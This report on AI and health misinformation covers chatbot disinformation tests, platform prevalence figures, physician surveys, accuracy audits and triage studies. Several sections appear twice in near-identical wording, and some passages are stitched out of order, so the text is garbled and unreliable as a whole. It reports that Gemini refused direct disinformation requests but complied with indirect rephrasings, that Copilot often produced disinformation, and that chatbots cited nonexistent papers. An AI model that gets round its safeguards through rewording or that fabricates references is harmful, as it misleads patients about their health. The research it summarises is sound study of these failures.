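Claude and ChatGPT produced no disinformation. The 90 requests were not a random sample of everything people might ask, and even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also sent each request only once, and someone who kept trying might get disinformation where they did not.

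Gemini refused every direct request for disinformation but complied with nearly every indirect one, so a test of only direct requests would have given it a perfect score. Modi and colleagues conclude that its safeguards responded mainly to the wording of a request rather than its content.

ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series, but ChatGPT produced no disinformation and Copilot produced it 60 times out of 90. The cause may be the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, or the instructions and filters that OpenAI and Microsoft added to the models. Either way, the name of the underlying model is not enough to predict how a product will behave.

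The earlier round, in 2023, used the same direct requests. ChatGPT and Gemini have improved since then, and Claude produced no disinformation in either round. Copilot, which refused every direct request in 2023, got worse. Modi and colleagues also list it among the systems that often produced disinformation in 2023, presumably in response to indirect requests. The Llama models produced some in both rounds, though on different platforms. Because progress between the rounds was uneven, the November 2025 figures are a poor guide to the models that have since replaced those tested. The test also covered only English text and six well-known myths.

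If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the person can go to one of the other four chatbots, so the strictest companies' safeguards do little to reduce the total supply of false health content. They matter more for people who would give up after one refusal. They also might not have stopped the thermometer leg video, because its script was mostly sales copy for a probiotic and did not need any of the six myths. The video depended on tools that imitate faces and voices, which Modi and colleagues did not test.

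People can also build a chatbot that misleads its users. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which Baydili and colleagues summarise, the team gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions falsely, and 88 of 100 answers contained disinformation. That figure does not measure how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

### How much of what people see comes from AI

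No one has a good estimate of how much of the false health content people see comes from AI. To make one, researchers would need a random sample of what people view, a check on each health claim and a reliable way to tell whether AI was involved. The platforms hold the viewing data, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody outside the companies can measure exposure, because platforms have withdrawn the access that let academics study how content spreads.

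The closest attempt covers France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. For *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the non-profit Science Feedback and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts on health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. They drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, so that the sample resembled what people see. Professional fact-checkers then judged each sampled post. The AI figures come from Science Feedback's accompanying summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The last column is the product of the other two.

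| Platform | Sampled posts containing misinformation | Share of that misinformation with AI images or video | AI-made misinformation as a share of all sampled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | None found | None found |

Health misinformation made up 57% of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. Health misinformation with AI images or video therefore made up about 3.4% of the sampled posts on TikTok and 1.4% on YouTube. Across all platforms and subjects, only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation carried a visible label.

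Judging by these figures, most of the false health content that people saw on TikTok and YouTube probably had no AI images or video. Health made up about 43% of misinformation on the six platforms combined. If that share was the same on TikTok and on YouTube, AI images or video appeared in roughly a third of the health misinformation on TikTok and just over a quarter on YouTube. If health made up 60% on each, the proportions with AI images or video would be nearer 23% and 19%.

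These figures may be too high or too low. Half of Science Feedback's search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, so the sample contains more false posts than an ordinary feed would. But the AI measure covers only images and video, so it misses false posts that a chatbot wrote and a person published under their own name. The fact-checkers may also have missed convincing fakes. The data are more than a year old, and AI tools improve quickly.

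British evidence suggests that false content made with AI is growing rapidly, but it is a weaker guide to how much of it there is. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 fact checks and articles that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 on content that AI had or might have helped to make. These made up 24% of all Full Fact's checks in the period. A year earlier, the share would have been 8%.

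However, Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking rather than a random sample, and its interest in AI may have grown as AI fakes became more common. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in another 13. Counting only those 46 would lower the 24% to about 10%. The most common evidence was a visible or audible glitch, found in 68 cases, so the collection may overrepresent clumsy fakes. Only 10 cases concerned health, while 71 concerned politics. This does not contradict Science Feedback's finding that health was the main subject, because Full Fact's choice of claims follows the news.

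AI-made misinformation may also spread further than other kinds. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compared how common different kinds of misinformation were among viral posts, defined as the top 1% each month by retweets, likes and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all the misinformation images studied, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. For real pictures with false captions, the ratio was 0.91. The comparison covered all subjects, not just health, and cannot show that people shared the posts because of AI.

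Large audience figures can overstate how many people saw or believed a false claim. Maldita.es counted 81.5 million followers, but one person can follow several accounts, and most followers see only some posts. The video about cancer-starving fruits had about 19,000 views. People who view a video may also not believe it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe an AI-generated video of a cruise ship dumping sewage that had more than 1.8 million views, with comments that overwhelmingly dismissed it as fake. However, they judged that the menopause video could harm health, because some viewers evidently believed it and could buy the product.

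### What doctors hear from patients

The Physicians Foundation's *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation* reports a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 US physicians, conducted with the medical news site Medscape. In it, 69% said they encountered patients influenced by misinformation at least a moderate amount of the time, up from 61% in 2025. About a third (34%) said misinformation often or very often led to a breakdown of trust with patients, and 45% said it often or very often led patients to refuse recommended care.

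TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that physicians mostly blamed sources other than chatbots for patients' misinformation. Of the physicians, 85% said social media contributed often or very often, and 74% said this of influencers and of word of mouth. Only about a third said AI frequently contributed, while 49% said it sometimes did. When asked for the single biggest source, 48% named social media and 3% named AI chatbots. In addition, 28% said government health agencies very often spread misinformation.

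The survey suggests that doctors don't think chatbots are the main place where patients pick up false beliefs, which is a narrower claim than TechTarget's conclusion that AI is not behind the rise. AI's role also depends on how a claim was made, and the survey's categories only describe where patients met it. A patient who watched the fake Taylor-Robinson would count under social media, even though AI made the video.

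Doctors' impressions also depend on what patients tell them. A patient may not mention a chatbot, and may not know that AI made a video. Many users in KFF's March survey asked a chatbot and then did not see a doctor, so doctors would not know about such cases. The survey of doctors is good evidence that misinformation is a routine part of medical work, but weak evidence about AI's share of it.

### What AI changes, and whether it adds to the total

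AI makes false health content cheaper to produce, lets one person produce more of it, and makes it easier to sell the same product in several countries. Science Feedback notes that Polish fact-checkers found AI doctors selling shilajit, a substance that some of the British fakes also promoted. Before AI, a seller who wanted a fake endorsement needed an actor or a willing doctor. Now a stranger can use a particular doctor's face and voice without the doctor knowing.

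People wanted relief from menopause symptoms and a cure for cancer long before AI could generate videos, and worried relatives still pass on false claims by word of mouth. Even with AI, a seller needs followers, a recommendation algorithm or paid advertising to reach an audience, and all of these depend on the platforms. In October 2025, accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation got about 11 times as many interactions per post as credible accounts with similar followings on YouTube, and about 9 times as many on Facebook. On YouTube, 81% of the low-credibility channels eligible to earn money appeared to be doing so, compared with 90% of credible ones. These advantages apply whether or not AI made the videos.

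AI could help spread false health content as well as make it. DeVerna and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could pose as many independent people who all agree on the same health claim. So far this is more of a warning than a measured effect on health content.

Cheap AI videos might add to the misinformation people see or, if attention is the scarce resource, mostly replace false videos that people would have made anyway. Science Feedback's two measurements offer a limited test. Between spring and October 2025, misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% of sampled posts on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, while it stayed roughly the same on Facebook, X and Instagram. AI-made misinformation was also most common on TikTok and YouTube, as one would expect if AI adds to the total.

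But Science Feedback changed how it collected posts on those same two platforms, because TikTok and YouTube gave it direct access to their data for the October round. The group believes the results are still comparable, though the new method could explain some of the rise. It began measuring AI content only in October, so no one knows how much of the spring's misinformation was made with AI.

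## How accurate chatbots' health answers are

Chatbots' wrong answers to health questions are mostly accidental, unlike the fake doctors that sellers post on TikTok. Published error rates range from about 5% to more than 50%, because researchers have tested different models on different questions and counted different things as errors. Chatbots have generally done best on settled medical facts and worse on open questions and on judging how urgently someone needs care. In a large trial, members of the public who used a chatbot did no better than those who looked things up in their usual way.

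### Four ways to test a chatbot

A 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache could have a cluster headache, which is not usually dangerous, or a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Researchers can use such a case to test a chatbot in four ways.

AI models now score highly on questions from medical licensing exams. These exams are easy to run and have an agreed answer key, so they are a good test of medical knowledge. But each question gives the chatbot the relevant facts and a set of possible answers, while someone asking about their own health may not know which facts matter.

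A written case describes a patient and asks for a judgement, such as how soon the patient should see a doctor. Researchers can use these cases to test chatbots on dangerous situations without endangering anyone. The result depends on how the author wrote the case and on whether doctors agree about the right answer, which they often don't.

In an audit of open answers, researchers ask the chatbot ordinary questions, such as "What causes a sudden bad headache?", and experts grade the replies. An audit can reveal omissions, invented references and misleading emphasis that an exam would miss. The measured error rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, and an audit can't show what a reader would do with the answer.

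In a user trial, researchers give people the case, let them talk to the chatbot, and compare their decisions with those of people who had no chatbot. Of the four, only a user trial measures whether a chatbot helps. Trials are slow, so the models tested are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the trial that included the headache case, also shows that a model's exam score poorly predicts how well people do when they consult it. The researchers collected 236 exam questions about the same conditions as their ten cases, and the models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right.

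### An audit of five chatbots

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published a widely reported audit in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Hedrih's (2026) *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) and Grok 2. Two experts on each topic rated the answers, judging 30% of the 250 somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

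The raters classed an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They also looked for false balance, which means giving unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. An answer could therefore count as problematic without containing a false statement, so the title of AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) is an overstatement.

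The researchers also chose questions that would push the chatbots towards misinformation. Some repeated common myths, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others were one-sided, such as "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" An accurate list of risks would still mislead if it left out the benefits. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such questions may have overstated how often chatbots give problematic answers in ordinary use.

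The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives these scores, where lower is better: −2.57 for vaccines, −2.12 for cancer, +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. A likely reason for the vaccine score is that health agencies and journalists have rebutted vaccine myths many times in plain language, so the statement a model is most likely to produce is true. Online advice about diets and supplements is more contested, and much of it comes from people selling something. A parent asking about the MMR vaccine was likely to get a better answer than someone asking about the carnivore diet.

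Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open-ended, about 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with about 7% for closed questions. The open-ended question "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes that some supplements are good for overall health, and a chatbot that simply answers it accepts that assumption. AIhub points out that most health questions people ask are open-ended, so the higher rate may be more relevant, although the researchers chose provocative topics.

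The answers almost always sounded confident. The only refusals were Meta AI's, to two questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references, none of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and some of the papers did not exist. Readers who see a list of journal articles have little reason to doubt the advice above it.

Grok did worst and Gemini best, but overall answer quality did not differ significantly between the five chatbots. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That figure probably includes answers with less serious problems, since the five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic answers.

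A chatbot's reported failure rate depends as much on the threshold for a bad answer as on the chatbot. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an earlier comparison by Draelos and colleagues, which used questions from patients seeking advice. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic but only 5% unsafe. For Llama, the figures were 43.2% and 13%. GPT-4o also gave unsafe answers 13% of the time.

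### False claims inside medical documents

People can also ask a chatbot to explain a pasted document, which may contain errors. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Mahmud Omar and colleagues examined how models handle such errors. They ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, according to a comment in the journal reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

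*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* tested models on three sets of material. The first was real hospital discharge notes, the summaries patients receive when they go home. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note. Physicians also picked 140 false claims from more than 760 online forum posts and validated a third set of invented clinical cases. The researchers asked each model to identify anything medically incorrect, so a model failed only if it accepted a false claim despite that request.

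Across the three sets, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. The rate was almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts, according to Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), a Reuters report. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted an altered note telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

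The comparison between notes and posts can't establish that on its own, because the two sets contained different claims. The notes included cold milk for a sore esophagus, which sounds reasonable, whereas the forum claims included the benefits of putting garlic in the rectum. The researchers also presented the same claims with different arguments attached, which is a better test of wording. Models were more likely to accept a false claim when told that a senior clinician endorsed it, which supports Klang's view. Telling them that many people believed the claim cut acceptance from about a third to about an eighth.

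Susceptibility also varied widely between models. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, while the worst model accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Most patients use large commercial models, so the 32% average probably overstates their risk. Models specially trained for medicine did worse than general ones.

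In a related experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), Mount Sinai researchers placed one invented detail in each of 300 written cases. Six widely used models repeated or elaborated on the detail in up to 83% of cases. Simple instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. Like the "bixonimania" case, these results suggest that grounding chatbots' answers in documents will be no safer than the documents themselves.

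The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The ten cases also covered common conditions with familiar symptoms, which may have helped the control group more than cases of rare diseases would have.

### Compared with web search and with doctors

In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The data support this for identifying a condition, but not for deciding what to do, where the groups performed similarly.

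Chatbots have done well in tests that don't involve human users. *Vaccine information* (Finnegan, 2025) describes a study in which Marcos Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put common health questions to search engines and to models including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama. The chatbots' answers were often more focused than the search results, which tend to be cluttered and may not address the question. When asked whether vaccines are linked to autism, GPT-4 replied that no credible evidence supports the claim. However, about 10% to 15% of the models' answers were inaccurate. Giving the models live search results helped, and with them some small free models matched or beat the best commercial ones.

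## How accurate chatbots' health answers are

Chatbots' wrong answers to health questions are mostly accidental, unlike the fake doctors that sellers post on TikTok. Published error rates range from about 5% to more than 50% because researchers have tested different models on different questions and counted different things as errors. Chatbots have generally done best on settled medical facts and worse on open questions and on judging how urgent a problem is. In a large trial, members of the public who used a chatbot did no better than those who looked things up in their usual way.

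### Four ways to test a chatbot

Suppose a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. It could be a cluster headache, which is painful but not usually dangerous, or a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Researchers can use a case like this to test a chatbot in four ways.

Chatbots now score highly on questions from medical licensing exams. These exams are easy to run and have an agreed answer key, so they are a good test of medical knowledge. But each question supplies the relevant facts and a set of possible answers, whereas a person asking about their own symptoms may not know which facts matter.

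A written case describes a patient and asks the chatbot for a judgement, such as how soon the patient should see a doctor. Researchers can use written cases to test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. The result depends on how the author wrote the case and on whether doctors agree about the right answer, which they often don't.

In an audit of open answers, researchers ask the chatbot ordinary questions, such as "What causes a sudden bad headache?", and experts grade the replies. An audit can pick up omissions, invented references and misleading emphasis that an exam would miss. The chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, and an audit can't show what a reader would do with the answer.

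In a user trial, researchers give people a medical case, let them discuss it with a chatbot, and compare their decisions with those of people who had no chatbot. This is the only one of the four study types that measures whether a chatbot helps. Trials are slow, so the models are usually out of date when the results appear.

The headache case comes from a user trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also checked how well exam scores predict what happens in a conversation, using 236 exam questions about the same conditions as their ten cases. The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching case right.

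### An audit of five chatbots

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of five chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked each one 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the models as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) and Grok 2. Two experts on each topic rated the answers, judging 30% of the 250 somewhat problematic and 19.6% (49 answers) highly problematic.

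The raters counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to harm or to an ineffective treatment. They also looked for false balance, which means giving unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. An answer could therefore count as problematic without containing a false statement, so the title of AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) is an overstatement.

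The researchers also chose questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Some were about common myths, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" Others were one-sided, such as "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" Even an accurate list of risks is misleading if it leaves out the benefits. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such questions may have overstated how often problematic answers occur in ordinary use.

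The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives scores on a scale where lower is better: −2.57 for vaccines, −2.12 for cancer, +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. Chatbots probably did better on vaccines than on nutrition because health agencies and journalists have rebutted vaccine myths many times in plain language, so a model's most likely answer is also the true one. Online advice about diets and supplements is more contested, and much of it comes from people selling something.

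Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open-ended, about 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with about 7% for closed questions. An open-ended question can contain an unproven assumption. For example, "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes that some supplements improve it, and an answer that only lists supplements leaves that assumption unchallenged. According to AIhub, most health questions that people ask in real life are open-ended.

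The answers almost always sounded confident. The only two refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references at a time, none of the 25 lists was fully accurate, and some of the papers did not exist. A list of journal articles gives readers little reason to doubt the advice above it.

Grok did worst and Gemini best, but overall quality did not differ significantly between the five chatbots. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. The 29 probably includes all of Grok's problematic answers, whatever their severity, because the five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic answers.

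A chatbot's reported error rate depends as much on what counts as an error as on which chatbot is tested. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an earlier comparison by Draelos and colleagues that used questions from patients seeking advice. Reviewers rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, but only 5% and 13% unsafe. A report could fairly use either standard.

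### False claims inside medical documents

People also ask chatbots to explain documents they paste in, which may contain errors. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported on how models handle such errors. They ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, according to a comment in the journal, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

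*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a test of AI models on three sets of material. For the first, the researchers took real hospital discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. For the second, physicians picked 140 false claims from more than 760 online forum posts. The third was a set of invented clinical cases that physicians validated. The researchers asked each model to identify anything medically incorrect, so a model failed only if it accepted a false claim after being asked directly to look for one.

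Across the three sets, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the rate at almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Several models accepted the advice in one altered note that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus should "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

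The comparison between notes and posts can't establish that on its own, because the two sets contained different claims. Cold milk for a sore esophagus sounds reasonable, whereas one of the forum claims involved putting garlic in the rectum. A better test of wording came from presenting the same claims with different arguments attached. Adding a senior clinician's endorsement made models more likely to accept a false claim, which supports Klang's view, but adding that many people believed the claim cut acceptance from about a third to about an eighth.

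Models also differed widely in how often they accepted false claims. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, while the worst model accepted up to 63.6% of the claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Most patients probably use large commercial models, so the 32% average likely overstates their risk. Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than general ones.

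Researchers at Mount Sinai had already run a related experiment, which Medical Economics (2025) reported in August. They placed one invented detail in each of 300 written cases, and six widely used models repeated or elaborated on it in up to 83% of cases. Simple instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. These results suggest that grounding, which makes a chatbot draw on chosen documents, will be no safer than the documents themselves. The chatbots that described the made-up skin condition "bixonimania" as real also repeated invented information.

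### How often ChatGPT Health misses an emergency

Many people use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, which found that nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or condition. The most disputed figure on accuracy is that ChatGPT Health recommends less urgent care than needed in more than half of emergencies.

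OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York published the first independent safety test of it in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then produced 16 versions of each case, for a total of 960 conversations, varying details such as the patient's race, insurance status and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 51.6% of the emergencies, and more care than necessary in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

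Each prompt asked for one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within a few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message and could not ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the data that Ramaswamy's team released. D was the sole correct answer in only four of the 60 cases. Each of those four had 16 versions, so the 51.6% is 33 out of 64 responses. Two of the four cases describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Mount Sinai reports that the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but those cases can't have counted towards the 51.6%.

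The error rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted. The 33 errors are 3.4% of all 960 conversations, but 28 of them came from the asthma cases, so ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma 88% of the time and ketoacidosis 16% of the time. It got one of the four emergency cases wrong in their basic versions, before the researchers varied the patient's circumstances. The 64 responses to these cases are also far less informative than responses to 64 different emergencies would be, because 16 versions of one asthma attack mostly test the same judgement. None of these rates can support a claim about emergencies in general.

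### How the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then put the 60 basic cases to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompts and also rewrote each case, with the same facts, in words a patient might use. The models answered either with a letter or in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted the prose into letters, and a doctor checked a sample.

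| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The same models under-triaged the same four cases between 17% and 50% of the time. Overall accuracy varied much less, staying close to the 80% that ChatGPT Health scored on these cases in Ramaswamy's data.

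The 50% miss rate is less alarming than it looks, because every answer counted as a miss told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A patient without a meter who followed that advice would go straight to hospital. But the scoring rules counted only the main recommendation, to be seen today, and often scored it as a C. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D every time.

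Some models did better in prose in a separate experiment, in which the researchers wrote their own asthma case and asked each model about it 25 times in each format. When limited to a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In prose, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but the researchers dropped that claim after the larger experiment suggested the opposite.

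So the 51.6% is not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but this does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because it was unavailable in their region, and the released data show that it answered C in 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma case that gave symptoms alone. Doctors disagreed about whether C was wrong. Ramaswamy's three physicians considered the case an emergency. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro's team did not think D was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. Three physicians working from published guidelines deserve more weight than one, but a real patient might also get different advice from different doctors.

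ChatGPT Health is supposed to show people at high risk of suicide an alert with a crisis line number. Ramaswamy found that the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. This is one of Ramaswamy's most worrying results, and the reply does not address it.

The rate of misses was much lower in a test with more emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies, and most of the tests were run in March 2026. The chatbots recommended too little urgency for 5.5% of the emergencies, or 8.1% based on clinicians' ratings of the cases. Among all wrong answers, 97% recommended more urgency than the case needed. For cases that needed care within a week, the chatbots were right less than 20% of the time.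 Recommending too much urgency is safer for the person asking, but it sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

Each message in that test contained every relevant fact and was typically 564 words long, so the results are close to a best case. Accuracy falls when models have less information. The six models in Fraile Navarro's study, answering in prose, were right in 84.7% of cases that included measurements such as blood tests and 72.6% of those with symptoms only. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports that models in a *JAMA Network Open* study settled on a single diagnosis too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open.

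A doctor would ask the patient for the missing information. In Fraile Navarro's study, 37% of the prose answers contained a question to the patient, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. The study did not test what the models would have recommended after a reply.

### What happens when people do the asking

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing among five options that ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally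 use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

When given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it did so in a little under half of cases.

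| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and by about another 34 because the participant left it out of the final answer.

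Models often failed to mention the right condition because people had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Andrew Bean says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited the answers they could get.

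The models also made mistakes. When two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than choosing from the suggestions at random. If someone has meningitis and a model lists it alongside two harmless explanations, that person may still settle on a harmless one.

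Researchers often replace human testers with a second AI model playing the patient, because it is faster and cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same ten cases. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and their success on a given case did not predict how well real people did on it. A company that relied on simulated patients would have had little warning that real people would do so much worse.

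The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it better because they can feel it, or worse because they are frightened. The ten cases covered common conditions with familiar symptoms, which may have helped the control group more than rare diseases would have.

### Compared with web search and with doctors

Many people would use a search engine if they didn't ask a chatbot. In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The data support that for identifying a condition, but the groups performed similarly when deciding what to do.

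Chatbots have done well in tests without human users. Finnegan (2025) reports in *Vaccine information* that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put common health questions to search engines and to models including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama. The chatbots' answers were often more focused than the search results, which tend to be cluttered and may not address the question. When asked whether vaccines are linked to autism, GPT-4 replied that no credible evidence supports the claim. However, about 10% to 15% of the models' answers were inaccurate. The models did better when given live search results, and some small free models then matched or beat the leading ones.

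The two studies are compatible because Fernández-Pichel and colleagues graded answers to ready-made questions, while Bean and colleagues graded the conclusions people reached after deciding for themselves what to ask. A chatbot may well be the better choice for "Are vaccines linked to autism?", which takes no medical skill to phrase, but no better than a search engine for "My head really hurts, what should I do?" AI summaries in search results also blur the comparison between chatbots and search engines.

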